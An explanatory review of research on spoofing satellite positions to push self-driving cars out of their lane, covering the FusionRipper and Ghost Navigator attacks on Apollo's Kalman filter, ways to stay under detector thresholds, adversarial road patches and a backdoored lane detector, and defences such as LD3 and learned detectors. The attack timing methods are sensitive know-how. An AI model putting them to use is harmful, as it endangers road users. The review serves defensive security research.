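Shen and colleagues chose Apollo because it was the only production-grade fusion system they could obtain, and because its design, based on a Kalman filter, is typical. Of 18 papers on fused localisation at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, 14 used a Kalman filter. Baidu released the fusion code only in compiled form, so they had to study it from its inputs and outputs.

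### How far the estimate has to move

A self-driving car steers to keep its estimated position in the centre of the lane, so spoofing that shifts the estimate to the right moves the car the same distance to the left. Apollo's perception software does not correct this error because its job is to detect obstacles, and the localisation software alone determines lane position.

For a lane of width $L$, a car of width $C$ and a road shoulder of width $S$, the car leaves the road when the sideways deviation exceeds

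$$\frac{L-C}{2} + S$$

and is completely in the next lane at $(L+C)/2$. With the widths that Shen and colleagues took for local roads (a lane of 2.70 metres, a car of 2.11 metres including mirrors and a shoulder of 0.60 metres), the limits are 0.895 metres for leaving the road and 2.405 metres for driving on the wrong side. On a motorway they are 1.945 and 2.855 metres. The car touches a local lane line after only 0.295 metres.

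### What fusion prevented

Shen and colleagues first looked for the largest deviation that any sequence of false positions could cause in ten seconds. At each satellite reading they tried hundreds of false offsets and kept the one that moved the position estimate farthest. This search does not prove that the result is the maximum, because a smaller shift at one reading might allow a larger one later, but it is far more thorough than any attack on a moving car could be.

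The researchers tested spoofing attacks on a four-minute drive that Baidu had recorded in Sunnyvale, California. In 76 per cent of the ten-second windows, even the best attack failed to cause a deviation of 0.895 metres. They also generated noise-free data for a car travelling at 45 miles per hour on a straight road, where the deviation never exceeded 0.076 metres.

The gate limited the shift from the first false reading to 0.06 metres, and the five LiDAR corrections that followed removed most of that shift before the next satellite reading. In this state, the filter behaves as sensor fusion is supposed to. When Shen and colleagues later tried random false positions as a comparison, the car went off the road in only 3.7 per cent of two-minute attempts.

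### The take-over effect

In 14 per cent of the windows from the real drive, however, the deviation passed two metres. It grew faster with each reading, closely following an exponential curve. Shen and colleagues found from the logs that the LiDAR positions stopped passing the gate in the later part of these windows, so the filter discarded these correct readings and accepted the false satellite positions. They call this the take-over effect. When they removed the LiDAR from the noise-free data, the deviation grew in the same way.

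The first section's worked example, where the estimate drifted until the filter rejected a correct scanner reading, is a simple version of the same failure. In that example, each false reading shifted the estimate by the same amount. Apollo's filter also estimates velocity and orientation, which a false position changes too. The position estimate then probably keeps drifting sideways between satellite readings, which would explain why the error grows faster over time.

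### Two satellite readings with a LiDAR correction between them

To find out what makes take-over possible, Shen and colleagues followed the error through the shortest useful sequence: a false satellite reading, an IMU prediction, a LiDAR correction and a second false satellite reading. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the distances of the two false positions from the true one, and let $e$ be the resulting error in the estimate. The first reading causes an error of

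$$e_1 = K_1\,\delta_1$$

where $K_1$ is the Kalman gain. The IMU prediction carries that error forward through the motion model $F$:

$$e_{\text{imu}} = F\,e_1$$

The LiDAR then corrects part of it:

$$e_{\text{lidar}} = e_{\text{imu}} - K_L\,(\Delta + e_{\text{imu}})$$

Here $K_L$ is the gain for the LiDAR reading, and $\Delta$ is how far the LiDAR position would have been from the filter's prediction without any attack. Sensor noise and imperfect matching mean that it is rarely zero. Finally, the second false reading pulls the estimate towards $\delta_2$:

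$$e_2 = e_{\text{lidar}} + K_2\,(\delta_2 - e_{\text{lidar}})$$

If the filter tracks only a sideways position, $F$ is 1. Setting $\Delta$ to zero as well reduces the four steps to one line:

$$e_2 = (1-K_2)(1-K_L)\,K_1\,\delta_1 + K_2\,\delta_2$$

The factor $(1-K_L)$ is the share of the first error that remains after the LiDAR correction. A large LiDAR variance makes $K_L$ small, so most of the error remains. If the gate rejects the LiDAR reading, $K_L$ is effectively zero and all of the error remains. A large state variance raises $K_1$, and usually $K_2$, so the filter gives more weight to each false position.

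### The same attack on a confident and an uncertain filter

In the one-number filter from the first section, with a GNSS variance of 0.09 m², a single accepted reading can move the estimate by about 0.22 metres when the state variance is 0.04 m². Raising the state variance to 1 m² increases that movement to about 1.88 metres, twice the deviation needed to leave a local road.

The five LiDAR readings after the satellite step now matter even more. The table shows the effect of five correct LiDAR readings after the largest accepted satellite step in each case, ignoring the small uncertainty that the filter adds between readings.

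| | Confident filter, precise LiDAR | Uncertain filter, precise LiDAR | Uncertain filter, imprecise LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variance before the false reading | 0.04 m² | 1 m² | 1 m² |
| LiDAR variance | 0.09 m² | 0.09 m² | 1 m² |
| Error after the false reading | 0.22 m | 1.88 m | 1.88 m |
| Largest LiDAR innovation accepted next | 0.67 m | 0.81 m | 2.04 m |
| Error after five LiDAR readings | 0.09 m | 1.88 m | 1.33 m |

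In the middle column the filter rejects every LiDAR reading. Accepting the false satellite position cut the state variance from 1 to 0.083 m², because the Kalman equations reduce the variance after any accepted reading, even a false one. The smaller variance narrows the gate around the wrong position, which excludes the correct one. In the last column the LiDAR readings pass the gate, but their stated variance is so large that all five together remove less than a third of the error.

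These variances are illustrative and much larger than Apollo's in normal driving, but large ones do occur. When Shen and colleagues ran Apollo's filter on 18 recordings of local roads from the KAIST Complex Urban dataset, the filter's average covariance ranged from 0.0032 to 33.4 and exceeded 1 in three recordings.

### Which factors mattered most

According to the derivation, the initial state variance, the LiDAR variance, the gap $\Delta$ and the IMU's measurements could also affect the deviation caused by the false positions. Shen and colleagues varied each in the noise-free data. The deviation increased with a higher state variance, a higher LiDAR variance or stronger acceleration. A small $\Delta$ helped to correct the error, but a large one made it worse because the LiDAR readings began to fail the gate.

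Shen and colleagues then checked which of the four factors accompanied take-over in the real drive. The odds of take-over were about 21 times higher when the state variance was high and 12 times higher when the LiDAR variance was high. The odds ratio was 6 for $\Delta$ and 2 for the IMU measurements, though the IMU result was not statistically significant. They concluded that take-over happens when ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching make the filter relatively uncertain.

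All of these odds come from one four-minute drive, and neighbouring windows probably overlapped, so the statistical evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest. The controlled changes in the noise-free data are better evidence of cause. Together with the derivation, they make a convincing case that the two variances matter, but a weaker case that the car's motion does not.

### FusionRipper and its results

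An attacker cannot read the filter's variance from outside, but can infer it from the car's movement. Shen and colleagues built an attack, FusionRipper, that exploits this in two stages. It first adds a small constant offset to the satellite position, which barely moves the car while the variance is low. When the car drifts towards a lane line, the variance is probably high, and the attack switches to a rapidly growing offset that triggers take-over.

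The researchers tested the attack on the Baidu recording and five recordings from the KAIST dataset, starting it at every satellite reading and measuring how often it caused a dangerous deviation. On every recording, when the attack could last up to two minutes, it succeeded from at least 97 per cent of starting points when the goal was to send the car off the road, and from at least 91.3 per cent when the goal was to send it onto the wrong side. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average.

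The high rates may seem to contradict the finding that 76 per cent of windows were safe. But that figure applies to ten seconds, and a two-minute attack can wait for a vulnerable moment. If each ten-second window had a 24 per cent chance of allowing a deviation of 0.895 metres, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in twelve would be

$$1 - 0.76^{12} \approx 0.96$$

which is close to the 98 per cent measured on the Baidu recording. Real windows are not independent, so this is only a rough check, but it shows how a defence that works most of the time can still fail on most journeys.

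Shen and colleagues confirmed that timing is essential by removing one stage of the attack at a time. On the Baidu recording, the full attack put the car off the road in 98 per cent of starts, the constant offset alone in 14 per cent, and the growing offset alone in 10 per cent. The growing offset alone usually fails because it begins when the LiDAR can correct it.

The headline rates were obtained with the best settings for each recording, which an attacker would not know beforehand. With settings chosen on other recordings from the same car, the rates fell to 84.2 and 80.7 per cent. These are probably better estimates of what an attacker could achieve under the study's other assumptions.

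Two fusion programs written for general robotics did worse than Apollo. FusionRipper succeeded from every starting point against both, but even random false positions put the car off the road in more than 95 per cent of attempts. Both programs already had errors of more than a metre without an attack, so these results reflect poor tuning more than FusionRipper's strength. The results also suggest that Apollo's careful tuning gives it real protection against crude attacks.

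### Does the rest of the software stop it?

The main tests measured only the effect on the position estimate. Shen and colleagues then ran a test with Apollo's steering controller connected, adjusting the recorded LiDAR and IMU data to match the car's changed path. The attacks' success rates were 97.0 and 93.9 per cent, almost the same as before.

They also ran the complete Apollo system, including obstacle detection and planning, in a driving simulator. The car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in the other. Two scenarios are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the other modules would not necessarily prevent a crash. Detecting lane lines with a camera might have revealed the deviation, but the Apollo release current at the time used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras. Shen, Luo and colleagues later used lane detection as a defence in *Lateral-Direction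 Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*.

### Limits of the evidence

Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker can make the receiver report any position, with the same uncertainty as a genuine one. They cite radio spoofing of phones, drones, yachts and Tesla cars. Apollo's RTK receiver is probably harder to spoof convincingly, because it also checks signals against a ground station and calculates its uncertainty from how well the signals fit together. If spoofed signals fit together badly, the receiver would report a larger variance, and the filter would give the position less weight.

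The attacker also has to follow the car closely and measure its position to within a few centimetres, for example from another self-driving car. Shen and colleagues simulated errors in this tracking and in the spoofed position. Realistic errors hardly affected the result, but errors three times as large cut the success rates on the Baidu recording to 84.3 and 74.2 per cent. They did not test the tracking on the road.

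The five KAIST recordings came without the detailed map that Apollo's LiDAR software needs, so Shen and colleagues assumed an ideal LiDAR that always reported the true position, with a fixed, typical variance. They argue that this made the attack harder, since LiDAR errors are one of the causes of take-over. They also picked the three local recordings on which Apollo's filter was most confident.

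With a perfect LiDAR, the error never exceeded 0.076 metres in the noise-free data, yet the attack nearly always succeeded on the KAIST recordings. Noise in the satellite and inertial data must have made the filter uncertain, or the "true" positions did not quite agree with the other sensors. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

It also treats Baidu's average error of 0.054 metres as a limit on ordinary errors, and concludes that a car that reaches a lane line is almost certainly under attack. But Wan and colleagues' own results include errors of 0.3 metres or more on about 0.5 per cent of the ordinary-road data. The conclusion is usually right, but an attacker relying on it would sometimes mistake a natural error for a vulnerable period.

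### The Ghost Navigator and the car's own motion

In *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues challenged Shen and colleagues' finding of no significant link between the car's motion and take-over. In turns where the car was also accelerating, they triggered take-over in 16.7 per cent of cases with little change in sensor noise. They then built their own version of the fusion, fed it noise-free data and varied only the motion. The gain for satellite positions rose with acceleration, and a given false offset moved the estimate farther. The rate of turning made little difference at a steady speed.

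In the same simulations, a constant false offset moved the estimate about 21 per cent less than expected at low speed and 15 per cent more at 15 metres per second. Above that speed, the excess levelled off at 16 to 17 per cent. When the team removed the satellite receiver's velocity reading from their filter's inputs, the excess was 16.7 per cent at every acceleration they tried. The velocity reading, which the simulated attack left correct, therefore seems to have protected the estimate at low speed but not at high speed.

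A plausible reason is that a smaller heading error can explain the same sideways motion at higher speed. Suppose the false positions imply a sideways drift of 0.5 metres per second that the velocity reading does not show. At a forward speed of 1 metre per second, the heading would have to be wrong by 27° to account for the drift. At 15 metres per second, an error of 2° is enough, and the filter can adjust its heading estimate by that much with little conflict with its other data.

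This explanation may not apply to Apollo, because the design that Wan and colleagues published takes only position from the receiver. Using data from a real car, Zhang and colleagues also found larger deviations at higher speeds in Apollo. But the car drove at 0.5 to 4.5 metres per second, and the deviations were all around five metres, so speed had little effect over this range.

Their attack starts the growing offset when the car accelerates or cruises fast, and does not need to test the filter first. With sizeable errors added to both their attack and FusionRipper, it put the car off the road in 82 per cent of attempts, against 59.5 per cent for FusionRipper, and on the wrong side in 73.5 per cent, against 45.5 per cent. The time it took to push the car off the road was also more predictable, with a standard deviation of 3.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 for FusionRipper.

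The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new attack, which began only in phases of driving already known to be vulnerable, while FusionRipper began at random points. FusionRipper also did much worse here than in Shen and colleagues' own test with tripled errors, possibly because the data or the teams' error models differed. The safer conclusion is that the car's motion, which is visible from outside, gives an attacker a second way to find a vulnerable moment.

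The most important advance in *The Ghost Navigator* is a test on a real vehicle. Zhang and colleagues ran Apollo 6.0 on a small self-driving car on a closed road, at 1 to 4 metres per second, and altered the satellite positions inside its software. The car struck the kerb both on a straight stretch and in a turn. Perception, planning and steering were all running on real sensor data, so the failure is not an artefact of recordings or simulators. The test used no false radio signals, and it gives little evidence of what would happen at motorway speeds.

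According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo kept this fusion design from version 2.0 to version 10.0. Baidu may have changed details inside the compiled code, but the publicly known design still uses the filter that FusionRipper defeated. In *Anomaly detection and secure position estimation*, Liu and Wang (2025) also designed an attack that passes the chi-squared test in a fused system and drives the car off the road.

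### Attacks on the LiDAR position

FusionRipper succeeds without falsifying the LiDAR data, but later work has shown that an attacker can corrupt the LiDAR position as well. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports real-world experiments in which false laser returns caused errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular LiDAR localisation algorithms.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents another LiDAR attack and a defence. The defence compares the LiDAR position with the motion measured by the IMU and switches to inertial navigation when they disagree. It detected the errors caused by the attack with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Giving LiDAR more weight in the filter would therefore make a car like Apollo's less vulnerable to false satellite positions but more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks.

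### Whether newer fusion designs do better

Shen and colleagues left open whether fusion methods other than the Kalman filter would resist take-over, and Zhang and colleagues also tested only Kalman filters. The main alternative is the factor graph. A Kalman filter summarises the past in one estimate and its covariance, whereas a factor graph keeps a series of recent positions and solves for them together to find the path that best fits all the measurements. A later measurement can therefore change how the software interprets an earlier one.

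That might help against take-over, since a run of LiDAR readings that agree with each other could outweigh a false satellite position accepted a few seconds before. But it depends on how the software handles measurements that disagree. *Adaptive Factor Graph-Based Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Fusion for Robust Positioning* (2025) describes a design that automatically gives less weight to satellite measurements that fit badly. On recorded city drives, it cut positioning errors by up to 41 per cent compared with a standard factor graph. This gain may not carry over to spoofing, because signals reflected off buildings tend to disagree with the other measurements, while the false signals in a slow-drift attack are designed to agree with them.

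*Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* describes a newer factor-graph design that combines satellite distances with motion measured by LiDAR and applies a chi-squared test between authentication checks. In tests with real LiDAR data, simulated GPS measurements and simulated spoofing, the design reduced the error that a spoofer could cause between checks. The LiDAR measures only relative motion, so the absolute reference comes from authenticated GPS signals, which ordinary satellites do not yet broadcast. The result therefore does not show that a factor graph using today's signals would have stopped FusionRipper.

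No one outside the companies that build other self-driving systems knows how those systems would fare. Shen and colleagues could not examine the fusion software of developers such as Waymo and General Motors. If those systems also use a Kalman filter with a chi-squared gate, they share the weakness in principle, although better sensors or maps could make the vulnerable periods rarer.

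## Checking position against lane markings and stopping the car safely

FusionRipper could push Apollo's estimated position sideways while the car's front camera still had a clear view of the lane lines. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), Shen and colleagues used that view in a defence called LD3, which compares the fused position with the lane lines in the camera image and stops the car if the two disagree by too much. They tested LD3 on recorded drives, in a simulator and on a slow test vehicle, and inserted the false positions in software each time.

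### Two measurements of one distance

A lane detector is a neural network that finds the painted lines in a camera image and describes each as a curve. The curves give the distances $d_{\text{left}}$ and $d_{\text{right}}$ from the car to the two lines, and the map supplies the lane width $w$. Either line then yields the car's offset from the lane centre, positive to the left:

$$D_{\text{cam}} = \frac{w}{2} - d_{\text{left}} \quad \text{or} \quad D_{\text{cam}} = d_{\text{right}} - \frac{w}{2}$$

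LD3 uses the nearer line, because where a lane splits, a wrongly detected line is usually the farther one.

The fused position gives the same offset by another route. The software looks it up on the map and measures its distance from the centre of the nearest lane. Suppose the car's true offset is $y$ and the fused position is wrong by $e$ to the side. With an accurate camera and map,

$$D_{\text{fus}} = y + e, \qquad D_{\text{cam}} = y, \qquad D_{\text{fus}} - D_{\text{cam}} = e$$

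The difference between the car's fused lane offset and the offset measured from the lane markings is the position error, wherever the car is in its lane. The fused offset alone is of little use for detecting this error, because the car steers to keep it near zero.

Comparing the camera's lane offset with the map's detects only sideways errors. A straight lane looks the same 20 metres further on, so an error along the road changes neither offset, though it could make the car brake too late for a stop line. An error of exactly one lane width would also go undetected, because the map offset is measured relative to the nearest lane. A slow drift would have to pass through smaller errors first, and the two offsets would disagree there.

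### Why the check stays outside the filter

The camera's offset could instead go into the Kalman filter as one more measurement. Shen and colleagues had already warned in the FusionRipper study that correcting the position this way is another fusion problem with the same weakness. After a take-over, the filter would probably reject correct lane readings just as it rejected correct LiDAR readings. LD3 compares the camera's offset with only the filter's final output, so the filter can't reject the lane readings before they reach the alarm.

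The camera adds information that the fusion hardly uses, because the LiDAR barely relies on lane markings. Shen and colleagues tested this by erasing the markings from recorded laser scans and, in another version, moving them sideways by half a lane. The average error of Apollo's LiDAR position was 0.064 metres with the original markings, 0.065 without them and 0.063 with the displaced ones.

### The alarm

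LD3 adds up the disagreement over time with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

$$S_i = \max\left(0,\; S_{i-1} + \lvert D_{\text{fus},i} - D_{\text{cam},i} \rvert - b\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

The detector raises the alarm when $S_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The allowance $b$ absorbs ordinary disagreement, so the sum does not grow in normal driving. Shen and colleagues set $b = 0.6$ metres and $\tau = 0.1$ metres. With these values, a disagreement of 0.8 metres raises the alarm at once, and one of 0.65 metres raises it after three readings, or 0.15 seconds if the detector runs 20 times a second. A disagreement of 0.6 metres or less never raises it.

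An attacker gains nothing against this check by drifting the position more slowly, because the lane markings are fixed. But the attacker can still hold the position about 0.6 metres off indefinitely.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Shen and colleagues ran the FusionRipper attack from 562 starting points in four recorded drives on local roads and motorways. LD3 detected every attack and raised no false alarms. An older method, which predicts the car's motion from its steering and throttle commands, did barely better than guessing. The researchers also drove about 25 kilometres at night and added a fast drift to 98 stretches of the recording. LD3 detected all 98 attacks and raised no alarm on the same stretches without the drift.

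The perfect scores warrant some caution. Shen and colleagues chose their settings on the same four drives, in which the normal disagreement always stayed below 0.6 metres. Although there were no false alarms in 98 night-time stretches, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent per stretch, which is far too high for a fleet of cars that stop at every alarm.

The study gives the delay as a distance. On the recorded drives, the deviation at the alarm averaged less than 0.5 metres, and no attack reached the lane line (0.7 metres) undetected. These figures are probably too favourable. A recorded car cannot react to a false position, so Shen and colleagues assumed that it would have moved the same distance the other way, and changed the camera's offset to match. They appear to have left the fused offset unchanged, which makes the disagreement $2e$ instead of $e$. That would explain why one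 attack raised the alarm at a deviation of only 0.36 metres. On a real car, the position error would probably reach 0.6 or 0.7 metres before the alarm.

### How the car stops

After the alarm, LD3 replaces the planned route with a path along the lane centre and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. From the average motorway speed at detection, 27.3 metres per second, that takes about seven seconds and 93 metres. The car needs a usable sideways position throughout. Steering by the camera alone would expose it to attacks on the lane detector, so LD3 combines both offsets in a small Kalman filter and gives them these variances:

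$$R_{\text{fus}} = \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\sum \lvert D_{\text{fus}}\rvert}{\sum \lvert D_{\text{cam}}\rvert}} + (1-\lambda)P_{\text{fus}}$$

$$R_{\text{cam}} = \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\sum \lvert D_{\text{cam}}\rvert}{\sum \lvert D_{\text{fus}}\rvert}} + (1-\lambda)P_{\text{cam}}$$

The sums cover a short window of recent readings, $P$ is the variance that each source reports for itself, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the fused offsets add up to four times the camera's and $\lambda$ is 1, the variances are 2 for the fused source and 0.5 for the camera, so the camera gets about four times as much weight. The source that shows the car farther from the lane centre gets less weight. An attacker who wants to move the car a long way has to create a large offset, which reduces the weight of the spoofed source.

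On the recorded drives, four of the 562 attacks pushed the car over a lane line while it was braking, but the car always stopped inside its lane. Shen and colleagues also tried braking while steering by the fused position alone. On one motorway recording, more than 75 per cent of the attacks then pushed the car off the road, even though LD3 had detected them.

They then ran the complete Apollo software in a simulator, ten times for each combination of road and defence. The table gives the average of the largest deviation in each run and where the car ended up.

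| Simulated road | Deviation at the lane line | LD3 | Alarm and braking only | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, low speed | 0.83 m | 0.47 m, in lane | 1.69 m, across the line | 7.94 m, off the road |
| Straight, high speed | 0.83 m | 0.69 m, in lane | 1.64 m, across the line | 7.93 m, off the road |
| City, straight | 1.00 m | 0.67 m, in lane | 1.02 m, hit the kerb | 1.84 m, hit a tree or barrier |
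| City, curved | 0.75 m | 0.43 m, in lane | 0.90 m, hit a lane divider | 0.97 m, hit a lane divider |

The last test used a real vehicle in a car park, running the open-source driving software Autoware at 2 and 4 metres per second. With LD3, its maximum deviation averaged 0.27 and 0.36 metres respectively, and it stopped within 0.1 metres of the lane centre. Without LD3, it had strayed more than two metres when the team pressed the emergency button.

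No single test combined the real fusion filter, a real camera and a moving car. The car in the recorded data could not react, and the simulator used true positions with an added error. The test vehicle took its lane offsets from the map because Autoware's lane detector could not measure them in metres.

The weighting rule may also fail against a slower attack. In the simulator and the car park, the false position drifted two metres in ten seconds, and the test vehicle had moved only 0.02 to 0.07 metres at the alarm. (The conference version of the paper, also by Shen and colleagues, gives about 0.5 metres, which is more likely to be the position error.) Because the vehicle had moved so little, most of the error still showed up in the fused offset, and the rule reduced that offset's weight as intended. If the drift were slow enough for the steering to follow, the fused offset would stay near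 zero while the camera correctly showed the car 0.6 metres off centre, and the rule would wrongly reduce the camera's weight.

Stopping in the lane is a compromise. Shen and colleagues rejected pulling over because the car would have to cross other lanes using a position it can no longer rely on. They argue that a following driver who keeps a safe distance can stop in time. But a stationary car on a motorway is dangerous, and an attacker who only wants to block a road can do so by setting off the alarm.

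### Attackers who know about the check

An attacker who knows the settings can keep the disagreement just under the limit. Shen and colleagues calculate that the car can then stray 0.7 metres, about as far as the lane line. Camera errors in the right direction can hide a larger deviation, between 0.82 and 0.99 metres for an average error and between 1.06 and 1.29 metres for a rare large one. To use those errors, the attacker would have to know in advance where they occur and control the fused position precisely, which FusionRipper cannot do.

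All these values are below the 1.3-metre deviation that would take the car off the local roads in the recordings. They are less reassuring on the narrower road used in the FusionRipper study, where 0.295 metres puts the car on the line and 0.895 metres takes it off the road. A fixed allowance of 0.6 metres is too large for such a road, and a smaller one would cause more false alarms.

### Roads altered to fool the camera

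The lane detector is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed a road patch whose stains look like ordinary dirt but bend the lane lines the network detects. They attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that uses a camera to keep a car in its lane. In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the attack steered the car out of its lane at least 97.5 per cent of the time. It took less than a second on average, while drivers take about 2.5 seconds to react.

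Sato and colleagues tested their attack without putting a full-size patch on a real road. They photographed a 1:12 paper model with OpenPilot's own camera, and the resulting steering angle was within 5 per cent of the predicted one. They also fed the attack's effect into the software of a real Toyota, which hit cardboard boxes in all ten runs, and its emergency brake never engaged. The attack still succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time against each of five standard methods of cleaning up the image, at settings that left normal driving unharmed.

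*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) recounts how small stickers on a road without lane lines steered a Tesla Model S towards the next lane. An attacker can also corrupt the detector during training. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes a network trained on poisoned data that misreads the lane when traffic cones are in view. The attack worked in 57 of 100 photographs taken on closed roads. But errors in single images do not always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that fooled one component more than 70 per cent of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system.

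A car using LD3 does not steer by the camera until LD3 raises an alarm, so a dirty-road attack by itself can only make the car stop. When Shen and colleagues applied the dirty-road effect during braking, the car strayed 0.08 metres on average. Anyone able to fool the camera could still make every car with this defence stop at the same spot.

To defeat both sources at once, an attacker would have to make the camera's offset follow the false position to within about 0.6 metres throughout the attack. Shen and colleagues consider this very hard because the practical attacks on lane detection that they knew of, including the one by Jing, Tang and colleagues in *Too Good to Be Safe*, put patterns on the ground, and FusionRipper cannot choose where on the road the take-over will happen. An attack cited by Sato, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available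 Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks* has since weakened that argument, because it uses a patch on the back of the vehicle ahead, which travels with the victim. Matching the two errors moment by moment would still be difficult.

### Missing markings, junctions, snow and old maps

LD3 switches off where the map shows no lane lines, mainly at junctions. Only 15 of 1,813 FusionRipper attacks (0.8 per cent) reached their goal there. The share could be higher for the Ghost Navigator attack, which targets moments when the car accelerates, including in turns.

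Unexpected gaps in the markings are more worrying, because LD3 reuses the last camera offset when the detector finds neither line. That value is normally close to zero, and the steering keeps the fused offset close to zero too, so a drift could go unnoticed until the lines reappear. Shen and colleagues report that this never happened with OpenPilot's detector, even though 170 of their 562 attacks took place on a drive with snow on the road. They did not test a road whose markings were completely buried.

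Camera-based lane detection can also be wrong without an attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, added shadows, reflections and tyre marks to simulated roads. The accuracy of current lane detectors fell by 5.27 per cent on average, and by 7.20 per cent with shadows. Errors like these can cause false alarms or, if they reduce the apparent mismatch in position, hide part of an attack.

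An outdated map has the same effect. If road workers repaint a lane 0.7 metres to one side, the camera and the map will disagree by that much, and LD3 will stop every car there until someone updates the map.

Some newer cars avoid outdated maps by drawing their own from camera images as they drive, but these maps are not independent of the camera. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that such software tends to draw roads as symmetrical. Even without an attack, one leading model drew about a third of forks and merges as symmetrical roads, and another did so for 60 per cent of them. On a real test vehicle, a flashlight or a printed patch at the roadside caused the same mistake.

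### Checking the camera by position, and driving on after an alarm

Sato and colleagues did the reverse, using satellite positions and public maps to detect attacks on the lane detector. Their system, LaneGuard, compares the shape of the detected lane with that of the road on the map. It detected 89 per cent of simulated dirty-road attacks on recorded drives, with a false-positive rate of 12 per cent. Some false alarms arose because an inaccurate satellite position put the car at the wrong point on the map, where the road already curved. Averaging over several camera frames did not help. LaneGuard relies on the position being roughly right, and LD3 relies on the camera usually being right, so a disagreement alone cannot show whether the position or the camera is under attack.

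*GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares the distance to the lane line measured by a camera with the distance calculated from the satellite position and a map. A neural network learns how the difference between the two normally varies and raises an alarm when the difference departs from that pattern. Against a slowly growing error, the network detected 90 per cent of the false readings after a delay of 0.6 seconds, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. A CUSUM test on the same data took 0.9 seconds, and only 73 per cent of its alarms were correct. All the attacks were simulated, some of them on recorded drives.

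After an alarm, Chen and colleagues' system discards the satellite position and keeps driving with the inertial sensors, the camera and the map. Liu and Wang report that a similar method also kept a car on the road in closed-loop tests. Driving on avoids a stop on the motorway and makes a false alarm much less disruptive. But the lane lines correct only the sideways position. On a straight road, a 1 per cent error in measured speed would put the estimated position 10 metres out after a kilometre, too much for finding a junction. The system also relies fully on the camera, which LD3 does not, so if the camera raised the alarm by misreading a dirty road, the car would follow the false lane.

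## Learned detectors that compare satellite positions with a car's own motion

A check against lane markings works only where the road has markings and the map is current. Every car measures its own speed and rotation, and several research groups have trained neural networks to compare that motion with the motion the satellite positions imply. Such a detector can run on almost any road, but it has no independent measure of the car's absolute position.

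### From predicted distances to a test bench

Dasgupta, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based GNSS Spoofing Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from one reading to the next. It predicts from the car's sensors how far the car will travel between two satellite readings. The detector raises an alarm when

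$$\lvert d_{\text{GNSS}} - d_{\text{pred}} \rvert > \epsilon_{\text{GNSS}} + \epsilon_{\text{pred}}$$

Here $d_{\text{GNSS}}$ is the distance between the two reported positions, $\epsilon_{\text{GNSS}}$ is the receiver's position error and $\epsilon_{\text{pred}}$ is the largest error the network made when tested against true distances. Using the largest error keeps false alarms rare, but one bad prediction during testing permanently loosens the threshold. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) also takes its thresholds from the largest mismatch, using recorded Honda drives with simulated attacks, and adds a clustering method that picks out readings unlike the rest.

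In 2023 the German company ANavS and Airbus finished a test bench for ESA. *Secure PNT with Sensor Fusion and Machine Learning* (Bensch, Mittmann et al., 2023) describes how the team drove a Volkswagen Golf around Munich and recorded the raw satellite signals along with data from an IMU, the wheels, a camera and a LiDAR. Software then added simulated spoofing to the recorded signals. This came closer to a real attack than editing finished coordinates does, because the receiver had to process the false signals itself.

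In the team's detector, a recurrent autoencoder learns to compress a series of measurements into a few numbers without labelled examples. A classifier trained on examples labelled as genuine or false then decides whether spoofing is under way. The team tried the detector on two kinds of measurement. One was the correlator output, which shows how well the receiver's stored code matches the incoming signal at several small time shifts. A genuine signal gives a triangular pattern, which changes when a false signal takes over. The other was a comparison of wheel speed with the speed calculated from GNSS and the IMU.

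The detector was about 99 per cent accurate with correlator data, according to the project's final presentation by Bensch, Henkel and Wendel (2023), but about one in six of its alarms on GPS signals was false. With wheel speed, it classified 97.5 to 99.6 per cent of the data correctly when there was no spoofing, but only 79.6 to 91.2 per cent when the false position drifted smoothly away. A small drift barely changes the apparent speed, so wheel-speed data provide only weak evidence of it.

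After an alarm, the system discarded the suspect signals and relied on its other sensors, including camera images matched to a stored road map and simulated distances to mobile-phone masts. Its position estimate was then almost as accurate as without spoofing. With this response switched off, the estimate took about 66 seconds to recover after a drifting attack ended. A commercial receiver given the same signals resisted the drifting and rebroadcast attacks, though it often gave no position. A false-time attack fooled it.

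### The Alabama and Clemson study of slow drift

The group that built the LSTM detector went on to study slow-drift spoofing in a project for the US Department of Transportation. In *Multimodal In-Vehicle Sensor Fusion for Cyber-Secured Autonomous Navigation*, Rahman, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) modelled such an attack using satellite distances they had recorded on the University of Alabama campus. They did not transmit false signals or feed them to a receiver, although they state in their summary that field experiments confirmed the threat.

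They treated the distances recorded on a right turn as genuine and those recorded on a left turn at the same intersection as false. The two sets were almost perfectly related for each of eight satellites, so they concluded that a spoofer could calculate convincing false distances from genuine ones.

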